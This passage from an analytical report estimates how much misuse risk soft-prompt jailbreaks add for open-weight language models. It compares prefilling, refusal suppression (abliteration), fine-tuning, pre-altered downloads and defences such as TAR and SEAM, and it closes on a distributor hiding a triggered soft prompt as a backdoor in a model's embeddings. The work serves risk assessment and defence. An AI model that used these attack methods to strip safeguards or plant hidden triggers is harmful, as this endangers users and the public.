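With the single best strategy and its five versions, the success rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120b and one version of Qwen3-Next. With all the strategies together, it was close to 100% for nearly every model. The most resistant of the large models was the version of Qwen3-Next that reasons at length before it answers. The best general strategy succeeded about 32% of the time against it, and all of them together 75%. An opening written specifically for this model succeeded 54.8%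 of the time, and a further adjustment raised that to 83.8%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

Several reasoning models set out the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because the content was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions. That seems right for open-weight models, since the person running one can also read its reasoning.

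Like other jailbreaks, prefilling can make a model less capable. Without it, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of problems on a mathematics benchmark. The general strategies that worked on this model also cut its reasoning short and lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. A prefilled opening tailored to the model lowered the score by only 4.8 points and succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests. Most strategies lowered the Qwen3-Next models' scores little or not at all.

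Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful replies were factually correct. They expect most to be, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. The losses on gpt-oss make this less certain, though the researchers point out that many harmful requests need factual knowledge more than reasoning. Their test requests were also fairly general, so the results are weaker evidence about the specialised technical questions a capable attacker would ask.

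### Suppressing the signal behind refusal

Someone with the weights can also suppress a model's refusals directly. In 2024, Arditi and others found that refusal in 13 chat models depends on a single internal signal, and that suppressing it makes a model stop refusing while most of its other behaviour stays the same (recounted in Young, 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*). This technique, called abliteration, needs no training on harmful examples and can be done with a single graphics processor.

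Struppek and colleagues tested copies of three models that others had altered in this way, making five attempts at each request without prefilling. The success rates were 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 91.6% and 78.2% for the two versions of Qwen3-Next. An attacker achieved roughly the same rates with all the prefilling strategies on the original models. A judge model usually chose the prefilled replies as better for gpt-oss and the altered copies' replies as better for Qwen3-Next.

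The original discovery is two years old, and developers may have since made newer models harder to alter. One recent method's creator claims that the older technique increasingly fails on the latest models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer. Young altered them all with the same search budget, sent them 972 harmful requests, and used a judge model to count the remaining refusals.

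Newer models did not consistently keep more refusal than their predecessors. The difference ranged from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more with the older kind of technique, and from 26 points less to 34 points more with the recent method. Only one difference, an increase for the older technique in the OLMo family, was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. For Google's Gemma models, the increase came from a set of requests about malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer model kept less refusal than the older one.

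Young measures the refusal left after a fixed amount of searching, so an attacker who searched longer might remove more. Nobody has checked the judge against human labels on altered models, and the recent method was run only once on each model. Even so, the results don't support a general claim that newer open-weight models resist this kind of alteration.

Young reviews several purpose-built defences. One cut the success rate of an attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Other defences, designed against fine-tuning, still let 79% to 98% of requests through on Llama 3.1 8B when the attacker could pick the best of 96 attempts at suppression, compared with 99% for the undefended model. Premise 2 also requires only one method to work, so a defence that stops suppression doesn't refute it if prefilling or fine-tuning still succeeds.

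A more interesting defence is to train the model to give false answers to most dangerous questions once attackers have removed its refusals. The attack success rate could then be high while the attacker gets little of use. Other work that Young cites found that suppressing refusal in a model without such a defence increased its compliance much more than its ability. The share of unsafe requests it complied with rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

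### Models that someone else has altered

People who would rather download an altered model have plenty of choice. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Three attempts to count altered models give different totals:

- 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original altered models that appeared on the hosting site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models.
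- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on the same site.
- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608.

The totals depend on whether one counts copies and what one considers an altered model. 10a Labs sorted its candidates with a language model and did not check the results against human judgement. The number of models is also a poor measure of the danger, since an attacker needs only one that works well.

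Download counts are better evidence of use, but they need careful interpretation. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. The most popular entry on their list, with 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that nobody had altered to remove refusals. Without it, the average drops to about 13,700. The ten most popular entries each had at least 2.5 million downloads, so together they account for roughly a quarter of the total or more, and the typical altered model must have far fewer than the average. Download counts also don't measure the number of users, because one person or program can download the same file many times.

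Sokhansanj also found that the top 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. More than half of the models came in a format meant for ordinary consumer hardware. According to 10a Labs' summary of this work, the altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a downloaded model may still refuse sometimes. Size made no difference to how well the alteration worked, and some versions with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as versions with 70 billion.

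Altered models have also become easier to make. Before November 2025, according to 10a Labs, making one required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a program appeared that automates the process, and output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338. Most makers had published only one model, and the new program made it more common to publish several.

Removing these models from a hosting site has a limited effect. Bengio and colleagues consider it a significant barrier for many casual users, who may not look further, but not for motivated ones. A large part of the reason is that people other than the original makers produce most of the compressed copies and store them under separate accounts and on other sites. One account that had published 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's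 models remain available elsewhere. But three accounts had produced 52% of all the compressed copies, so action against a few large distributors might achieve more than removing individual originals.

10a Labs also found 1,643 public GitHub projects that use or recommend an altered model, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The projects favoured models that were easy to install, which suggests that convenience matters more to these users than the most thorough jailbreak. A soft prompt is inconvenient because the user needs the exact model it was made for and software that accepts vectors.

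Premise 2 is therefore well supported for current open-weight models. Anyone who can run such a model can write the beginning of its reply, suppress its refusals, fine-tune it or download a copy that someone else has already altered, and at least one of these methods has worked well on every major model family tested. Hardware limits what people can do with the largest models, but it limits the search for a soft prompt at least as much, because computing gradients takes more memory than generating text. The premise would fail for a model that resisted all the other methods but could still be jailbroken with a soft prompt. None of the hardened models that Hossain and colleagues tested came close to fitting that description.

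## How much risk is added

People who hold the weights can already get past a model's refusals in several ways, so a soft prompt adds risk only if it has some advantage over the other methods. It might work on requests where they fail, produce more useful answers, cost less, or be easier for unskilled people to use. According to Premise 3, it has no real advantage in any of these respects.

### Two baselines

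Most writing about marginal risk in AI concerns how much risk publishing a model's weights adds, compared with keeping them private. In the LessWrong exchange, the weights are already public, and the question is how much risk one more technique adds.

Let *R*(*w*, *T*) be the risk of misuse, where *w* is 1 if the weights are public and 0 if they are private, and *T* is the set of jailbreak techniques that people know. Publishing the weights adds

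$$R(1, T) - R(0, T)$$

and a new technique *s*, once the weights are public, adds

$$R(1, T \cup \{s\}) - R(1, T)$$

Suppose a model behind a chat service answers 5 out of 100 harmful requests. Someone with the weights can get it to answer 95 using known methods, and 97 by also using soft prompts. Publishing the weights then adds 90 answers, and soft prompts add 2 more.

The easier it is to remove a model's refusals, the less risk a new jailbreak adds and the more risk comes from releasing the weights. The LessWrong author's conclusion is therefore not a reason to worry less about open-weight models in general. Premise 2 makes soft prompts look unimportant, but it is also one of the main arguments against publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

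### Marginal risk in policy

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Its framework for assessing this risk has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who poses it, establishes how large the risk already is without open models, and establishes what defences already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

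Comparing an open model with what already exists can change the conclusion about how much risk it adds. For example, a model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that alone doesn't show that it adds risk if the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six.

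They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. For sexual images of people made without their consent, they judged it considerable, because fine-tuned open models let non-experts produce images of specific people. Both judgements date from early 2024, and the one about software flaws may no longer hold because open-weight models have since become much better at cyberattacks.

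Several of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so they had some stake in the outcome. They do acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

The US government used the concept later in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on open-weight models. According to NTIA's *Background*, the chapter that explains the method, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

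- It is greater with public weights than with private ones.
- It is greater than the risk from smaller models and from other technologies, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights that are already public.

The last condition is the closest to the LessWrong argument because its baseline includes everything people can already download, but it concerns the next model rather than the next technique. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that the executive order that had commissioned the NTIA report was rescinded on January 20, 2025.

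NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release. New jailbreaks are easier to assess because anyone can test them on public weights and compare them with older methods.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also uses this concept, describing a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by how much a release would increase or decrease a risk relative to existing alternatives. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues present this as one approach and call it complex in practice, because a release's effect depends on context and is hard to estimate.

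The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, uses marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. A model more capable than the best closed ones needs the most intensive evaluation and outside audits, while one well below them needs only light measures. The framework also tells developers to repeat tests after a material change, such as a new training method or new tools for the model. It lists only changes that a developer makes and omits jailbreaks that others discover after the release, which can also make an old assessment obsolete.

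None of these documents was written to assess a single attack technique, but the steps of Kapoor and colleagues are easy to adapt. The threat is a person who runs an open-weight model and wants an answer that it refuses to give. The existing risk is what that person can already get through fine-tuning, prefilling, suppressing refusal or downloading an altered copy. The only defence left on their machine is the model's training. The remaining step is to find evidence that soft prompts add to the existing risk.

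### A comparison on six models

The most direct evidence comes from Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*. They tested five older attacks and one of their own on the same 100 harmful requests and the same six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The requests cover ten subjects, including malware, fraud, physical harm and disinformation. All six attacks require control over a running copy of the model.

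Soft prompts succeeded on 81.0% of the requests on average. Suppressing the internal signal behind refusal succeeded on 93.7%, and permanently disabling the neurons associated with refusal succeeded on 91.3%. Dubey and colleagues report 100% for their own attack. Soft prompts did better than an automated search for jailbreaking text, which succeeded on 75.2%, and an attack that blends the model's internal states for a harmful and a harmless request, which succeeded on 61.0%.

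These averages include two models that rarely refuse. Without any attack, SmolLM3-3B complied with 97% of the requests and Mistral-7B with 99%. Excluding these two, the averages are 79% for soft prompts and about 94% for suppressing refusal, so the gap between the two methods is a little wider on models that normally refuse. Soft prompts lowered Mistral-7B's compliance to 70%.

The comparison has the advantage that every attack faced the same requests and the same judge, a language model. The researchers then read every reply that it had marked as unsafe. But there are reasons for caution:

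- The paper is a preprint, and its authors were promoting a rival method. They had more reason to get the best out of their own attack than out of soft prompts.
- A request counted as broken if any of 20 attempts succeeded. Dubey and colleagues say that the older attacks usually produced the same kind of reply every time, so this rule mostly helps their own attack, whose results vary a lot.
- Their 100% on Qwen2.5-1.5B took up to 160 attempts on some requests. After 20 attempts it stood at 93%, slightly below the 95% for soft prompts.
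- A reply that provided only part of what the request asked for counted as a success, as did one that repeated harmful content in a loop. Nobody measured whether the replies were correct or useful.

Schwinn and colleagues tested their own soft prompts and found them slightly ahead of fine-tuning, so both groups ranked their own method first. This is a common problem in jailbreak research, where an attack's score can apparently depend a great deal on who runs it. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) collected published success rates for one well-known text-search attack on the same model, Llama 2 7B, and the same set of requests. The rates ranged from 23.7% to 88%.

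### The most a soft prompt could add

Fortunately, one can estimate how much soft prompts might add without knowing how well they work. Let *E* be the set of requests that existing methods already break and *N* the set that a new method breaks, and write |*E*| and |*N*| for their sizes out of 100. The new method adds only the requests that are in *N* but not in *E*:

$$|N \cup E| - |E| \;\le\; 100 - |E|$$

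Soft prompts can add risk only on requests where existing methods fail. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model that complied least often when simply asked, suppressing refusal worked on 92 requests and soft prompts worked on 58. Even if those 58 included every request on which suppressing refusal failed, soft prompts would add only 8.

The limit is in fact lower. Dubey and colleagues list three requests that none of the older attacks broke on this model, including soft prompts, which leaves at most 5. The same calculation for all six models gives the last column of this table, where the other figures are success rates in percent:

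| Model | Plain request | Soft prompts | Suppressing refusal | Disabling neurons | Most that soft prompts could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 58 | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 96 | 92 | 2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 88 | 93 | 93 | 4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 100 | 98 | 85 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 70 | 89 | 95 | 1 |

Each limit assumes that the attacker would otherwise use only the best of the three alternatives in the table. An attacker who tried all three would probably have fewer failures left for a soft prompt to fix. The limit is zero on all six models if the alternative is the new attack of Dubey and colleagues, because that attack eventually succeeded on every request.

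The three requests listed for Llama-3.1-8B are not especially dangerous. They asked for treatment plans for AIDS and schizophrenia and for a program that recommends investments. The older attacks failed on the same three requests with GLM-4-9B. A model that answers such a request with general information and advice to see a professional may count as having refused, even though its safeguards had little effect on the answer. But the list is incomplete. Dubey and colleagues also write that every older attack failed on a request for help with a school shooting, on all six models. That can't be true of every model, because in their own results soft prompts succeeded on all 100 requests with SmolLM3-3B. It may be true of some, so the requests on which the older attacks fail could include very dangerous ones.

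This calculation is more robust than the ranking of the attacks. If Dubey and colleagues ran soft prompts badly, the 58% figure is too low, but the limit of 8 stays the same because it depends only on the alternative. If they ran the alternative badly too, the true limit is lower.

The added risk depends on the requests and the models. The 8% failure rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 requests, and the true rate on similar requests could be between about 4% and 15%. The existing methods might fail more often on more specialised requests. Some methods also work less well on particular models. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three simple variants of prefilling on Gemma-7B, which together succeeded on only 22% of requests. If prefilling were the only alternative, another method could succeed on up to 78 more requests in every 100 on that model. But a person with the weights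 can also fine-tune the model or suppress its refusals, so another method can add at most the share of requests on which all of these methods fail.

### What success rates leave out

Premise 3 also covers cost and skill, which success rates do not measure. Success rates also do not show how useful the answers are or how easily an attack spreads from one person to another.

The calculation above could be misleading if one method's answers are more useful than the other's. Suppose suppressing refusal gets answers to 92 requests but only half are useful, while soft prompts get answers to 58 and 90% are useful. The attacker would have 46 useful answers from suppression and about 52 from soft prompts. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for soft prompts. However, Nikolić and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely preserves a model's ability, so the attacker already has a method that gives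 good answers, and soft prompts could improve on it only slightly.

Soft prompts fall between text search and refusal suppression in computing time. The text search in the study by Dubey and colleagues took about 730 seconds per request, and soft prompts were faster. Suppressing refusal needs some preparation for each model but very little work per request after that. If the preparation takes ten minutes and a soft prompt takes two minutes per request (both figures are invented), suppression takes less total time from the sixth request on. A universal soft prompt would avoid the repeated work, but attackers who want to ask many questions have no obvious reason to prefer it to suppression.

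Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran their whole prefilling experiment in about 7 hours on one powerful graphics processor, using three models and 100 requests for each. Searching for a separate attack text for each request took about 64 hours, and the longest search for universal texts took about 119. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, prefilling was at least as successful as the searches, at 90% and 99%. They conclude that defenders should treat prefilling, the simpler attack, as the more pressing threat.

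Even 119 hours of processor time is not much of an obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues quote a rental price of $1.80 an hour for this type of processor in February 2024, so the prefilling experiment would cost about $13 and the most expensive search about $214. Anyone seriously planning to do harm could pay either amount, so skill and convenience probably decide which method people use.

### The gain for people with little skill

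An argument from existing methods is strongest for skilled attackers. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis show this when they explain, in their paper's impact statement, why they published their attacks in full. They say that a motivated and skilled attacker already has plenty of well-documented methods to choose from, which is essentially premise 2. They infer that the effect of their work is mostly limited to "attackers with limited resources and understanding of LLMs".

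They present this as a reason for publishing, but in doing so they also concede that some people gain. Attackers with little skill may not be able to use the methods that skilled attackers already have, so a simple new method adds to what they can do. Such attackers probably far outnumber experts. The LessWrong argument has the same gap, because it assumes that everyone with the weights can use the other methods.

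The open-weight framework helps show who might gain by separating actors into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can do light fine-tuning, professional teams can do full fine-tuning and edit a model, and the best-resourced actors have means comparable to the model developer's. The more skilled groups can also publish altered models for ordinary users.

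Soft prompts don't seem to help the least skilled group much. Training one is harder than writing a prefilled opening, and even a ready-made one works only with the right model and software that accepts vectors as input. A person who can set that up can almost certainly download an altered model instead.

Someone could make soft prompts easier to use by building them into a simple program. This can matter, since the number of altered models being produced rose sharply once a program automated the suppression of refusal, although the technique was not new. But a program for soft prompts would have to compete with the existing one.

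### Small increments and a rising baseline

Another objection is that small increases in risk accumulate, even if each new method or model adds little. If every release raises a risk by 5% over the previous one, each looks acceptable compared with the last, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher. Bengio and colleagues, like Wallace and colleagues, warn that this can happen with open-weight models.

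*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's results for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a test of practical knowledge for work with biological agents. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and other open-weight models did about as well. By this comparison, the release added very little risk. But the best models were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance, which a comparison with other models alone doesn't show.

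One reply to this objection, from NTIA, is that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another, and that both open and closed models need their risks managed. NTIA uses marginal risk for the narrower purpose of avoiding stricter restrictions on open models than on other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for intolerable risk, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. Such absolute limits do not rise with each release. Under the open-weight framework, developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release.

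These replies seem right, but they weaken the idea that a small marginal risk is enough to justify a release. Developers can use marginal risk to judge whether a particular release makes things worse, but not whether things are already bad.

The objection has less force against jailbreak techniques than against models. Let *E*₀ be the requests that a given model answers without any attack, and *E*ₖ those that plain asking or at least one of the first *k* techniques gets answered. The contributions of *n* techniques then add up to

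$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(|E_k| - |E_{k-1}|\big) = |E_n| - |E_0| \le 100 - |E_0|$$

Jailbreaking techniques, no matter how many there are, can only add answers to requests that the model originally refused. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 out of 100 requests, and suppressing refusal alone accounts for at least 84 of those, which leaves at most 8 for all other methods combined. A model's capabilities have no such limit, since each new model may be able to answer dangerous questions that earlier ones could not.

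A method's marginal risk also depends on which methods already exist. If soft prompts had been the first jailbreak for Llama-3.1-8B, they would have raised the success rate from 8% to 58%, and suppression would then have added between 34 and 39 points. The order of discovery does not change how dangerous soft prompts are in themselves, but their marginal risk stays low only as long as the other methods work.

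Success rates also don't capture one way techniques can add up. Ten tools that each make jailbreaking slightly more convenient could together greatly increase the number of people who do it, even if none of the tools gets a model to answer a request that earlier jailbreaks couldn't.

### Evidence of real misuse

The strongest evidence of added risk would be a case in which someone used a soft prompt to cause harm they could not have caused otherwise. The laboratory tests of soft prompts by Schwinn et al. and Dubey et al. cannot show whether this has happened.

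The evidence for other methods is firmer. Kapoor and colleagues report several incidents in which people used open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. When they wrote in early 2024, they knew of no successful malicious use of open models to automate searches for software flaws. More recently, 10a Labs found malicious GitHub projects that use or recommend altered language models.

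*Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not yet occurred, but that this is not evidence of safety. It is especially weak evidence about any particular technique, because developers can't see what people do with downloaded models, and a harmful text looks much the same whether it came from a fine-tuned model, a prefilled reply or a soft prompt. An investigator would probably need access to a person's files to establish that they had used a soft prompt.

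## Cases in which the added risk could be larger

So far, this report has assumed that the attacker jailbreaks their own copy of an ordinary open-weight model. Soft prompts might add more risk if the model resisted other jailbreaking methods, if someone used an open model to prepare an attack on a closed one, or if the person running the model were the victim rather than the attacker.

### Models hardened against fine-tuning

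Premise 2 relies heavily on fine-tuning, and some researchers are trying to build models that resist it. If they succeed, soft prompts and other methods that don't change the weights become more valuable to an attacker.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, examined two such defences. With the first, called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates a hostile fine-tune during training. The developer then adjusts the original weights θ so that the model would still refuse after the attack. If ℒ measures how harmful a model is, the aim is

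$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]$$

The second defence, SEAM, makes hostile fine-tuning backfire. Let *g*₋ be the gradient of the loss on harmful replies and *g*₊ the gradient on harmless ones. Training pushes the cosine of the angle between them towards −1:

$$\cos(g_-, g_+) = \frac{g_- \cdot g_+}{\|g_-\|\,\|g_+\|}$$

A step that makes the model better at harmful replies then makes it worse at harmless ones, so the attacker is left with a model that complies but has lost much of its ability.

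Kuo and colleagues applied each defence to Llama 3.1 8B and then attacked the results without any fine-tuning. They tried one fixed opening for prefilling, and up to 96 variants of suppressing refusal, where a request counted as broken if any variant worked. These are the success rates in percent on three sets of harmful requests, according to a judge model:

| Defence | Requests | No attack | Prefilling | Suppressing refusal | Both |
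| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| SEAM | AdvBench | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| SEAM | HarmBench | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| TAR | AdvBench | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| TAR | HarmBench | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM offered little protection against suppression, which succeeded on 85% to 97% of requests with the undefended model. An attacker wouldn't need all 96 variants, because ten chosen for how well they did on separate requests succeeded on 70% to 96% of requests against SEAM.

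Prefilling looks weak in this table, but it was also weak against the undefended model, where it raised the rate on BeaverTails only from 13% to 20%. It was probably weak because it used a single fixed opening. Struppek and colleagues tried many openings and came close to 100% on most models.

TAR seems to have done better, but its figures are hard to trust. The paper reports 33% for suppression on HarmBench in its main comparison, but 77% in an analysis of what should be the same search. On BeaverTails it reports 26% in one experiment and 83% in another. TAR also reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, so few developers would want to release such a model.

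Neither SEAM nor TAR prevented jailbreaking by fine-tuning. In the experiment that included fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 76.6% of BeaverTails requests with the undefended model, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR.

Kuo and colleagues then added their own defence, which trains the model to stay safe after someone has suppressed its refusals. Together with TAR, it lowered the success rate of suppression to 67% and that of fine-tuning to 43%. By the calculation in the previous section, soft prompts could then add up to 33 answers per 100 requests, compared with at most 5 on the ordinary models that Dubey and colleagues tested. The two studies used different requests, and 33 is again a ceiling rather than an estimate. But when developers defend better against the known methods, those methods get fewer answers, so a new method could add more.

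*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, makes a similar point with a wider range of models. It covers Qwen3.5-9B, a small model called SafeLM whose developers built safety into pretraining, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with a self-destructive safeguard. It used two kinds of attack that leave the weights unchanged. One combined prefilling with a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), and the other suppressed refusal in the model's internal activations. The abstract reports substantial increases in harmful replies but gives no figures. Kuo and colleagues report that the same Llama model with SEAM complied with 5% of BeaverTails requests without an attack, 14% with prefilling, 38% with refusal suppression and 61% with both.

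Neither study tested soft prompts. If fine-tuning became harder, an attacker would probably try prefilling and suppression next, because they need no optimisation. These methods have so far worked on hardened models, so soft prompts may be redundant for attacking those models too.

Some defences also train against attacks that resemble soft prompts. One of the five hardened models that Hossain and colleagues tested was made with latent adversarial training. In this method, the developer searches for changes to the model's internal activations that produce harmful replies, then trains the model to refuse despite those changes. There is no obvious reason to expect a defence to stop fine-tuning and suppression but miss soft prompts.

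Claims of strong defences also need independent checks. Hossain and colleagues note that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack the models, the best of them withstand only several hundred steps.

### Models that never learned the material

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no such knowledge to elicit. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did not noticeably reduce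 the models' other abilities.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biology. A model can score well on these multiple-choice tests without the knowledge they are meant to measure. For example, always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

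The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried an attack much closer to a soft prompt. With full access to the model, they optimised changes to its internal representation of the prompt so that it would answer questions correctly, then tested these changes on other questions. The attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but not in the second format. They suspect that it taught the model a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. Recovering real knowledge should have improved the model's answers in both formats. In the Harry Potter experiment, by contrast, the facts were still in the model after unlearning.

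Premise 2 is weaker for a filtered model, since prefilling and suppressing refusal can't bring out facts that the model never learned. But a soft prompt can't do this either, except in so far as the examples used to train it supply the facts. Someone who wants answers from such a model has two better options:

- They can put the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions when they also received a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard after pretraining stopped this, but no model resisted fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. An attacker who can find the passage can also read it, so the model probably adds little.
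- They can fine-tune the model for longer. O'Brien and colleagues say themselves that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The harmless stand-in dataset and its questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data may be much harder to obtain.

The evidence is limited because the models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so they had no refusals to overcome. The tests also measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm.

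Filtering also seems to work for some kinds of harm and not for others. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing research that removing text about a whole field of science can give lasting protection, but removing toxic language or text about narrower scientific topics does not. It is still unclear whether filtering can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with biology, but not to be toxic or to try to comply with a harmful request. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic content and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Prompts with several examples also worked on the filtered models. A soft prompt might work on such models too, but simpler methods already do.

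### Text prepared on an open model and used on a closed one

Someone could also develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and try it on a closed one. They don't need the closed model's weights, so premise 1 doesn't rule out the risk to that model.

The vectors themselves are almost useless for this, even if the closed model accepted them. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with an idealised example. Imagine two networks that always give the same output for the same input, but whose internal states are rotated relative to each other. Let *w* be the weights that turn the first network's internal state into its output, and let *Q* be the rotation. An attack that adds δ to the internal state changes the output of the first network by *w* · δ and that of the second by *w* · *Q*δ. Suppose the attacker chooses the δ of a given size that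 has the greatest effect on the first network. If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the ratio *R* of the second effect to the first has an average size of about

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With *H* = 4,096, this is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. A text attack changes the input, which both networks process in the same way, so it works equally well on both.

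Real models are neither identical in their outputs nor random rotations of each other, so the formula is only a guide, but experimental results are consistent with it. Gupta and colleagues divided eight language models into three groups, with all the models in a group using vectors of the same length. They trained universal soft prompts on one model and applied them to the others in its group. A judge model scored how helpful and harmful the replies were. Even soft prompts that had worked well on the original model mostly caused no increase in harmful replies on the others. Soft prompts did transfer between models whose internal representations were very similar.

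In one experiment, researchers searched for text jailbreaks on pairs of open-weight models that can also process images, then tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the attacks seemed to work better on models built on the same language model as those used in the search. A company that publishes an open-weight relative of its closed models may therefore be more exposed than others, although this experiment involved only open models.

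For closed models, Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 attack, developed on Vicuna, that had an effect of around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. All four are long outdated, so the figure is weak evidence about the closed models of 2026.

A closed model's external safeguards are a further obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect input classifiers to significantly reduce the success of prompt attacks but not stop them all.

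A calculation shows why both parts of that judgement matter. If a transferred text gets past a closed model's refusals 10% of the time, and the filters catch 90% of those cases, the text succeeds 1% of the time. Trying many such texts makes it more likely that at least one works. But a filter that catches one text will often catch similar ones, and the company may close the account before any of them works.

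The readable texts that Li and colleagues derived from optimised vectors resemble ordinary prose, so they might get past a filter that screens for strange wording. But the harmful request still has to appear in the prompt, and an output filter checks the reply regardless of the prompt.

Premise 1 fails here, but this doesn't show that soft prompts in particular add much risk. Attackers can already search directly for text that transfers between models, and on Llama 2, optimizing vectors and then converting them to text was barely better by the stricter measure. Most of the added risk comes from publishing the weights, which gives attackers a model to develop attacks on, rather than from the discovery of soft prompts. Soft prompts would add more risk if a method could turn them into text with little loss.

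### Soft prompts hidden in a download

The person who downloads a model may be the victim of a distributor who tampered with it before passing it on. This person wants the model to work as its developer intended, but the LessWrong argument considers only people who want the safeguards gone. Its conclusion would therefore miss this danger even if every premise were true of the distributor.

Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024), in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, showed that a distributor with full access to a model's weights can hide a soft prompt inside the model. The distributor trains a vector in the usual way and writes it over the embedding of some token. Whenever that token appears in the input, the model receives the soft prompt. In a model with 7 billion weights and vectors of 4,096 numbers, this changes fewer than one weight in a million. Yang and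 colleagues say that the weights stay unchanged, but they mean the weights other than the embeddings.

They tried this on four open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, for several purposes:

- With the trigger in the input, the models produced a fixed false or threatening sentence almost every time.
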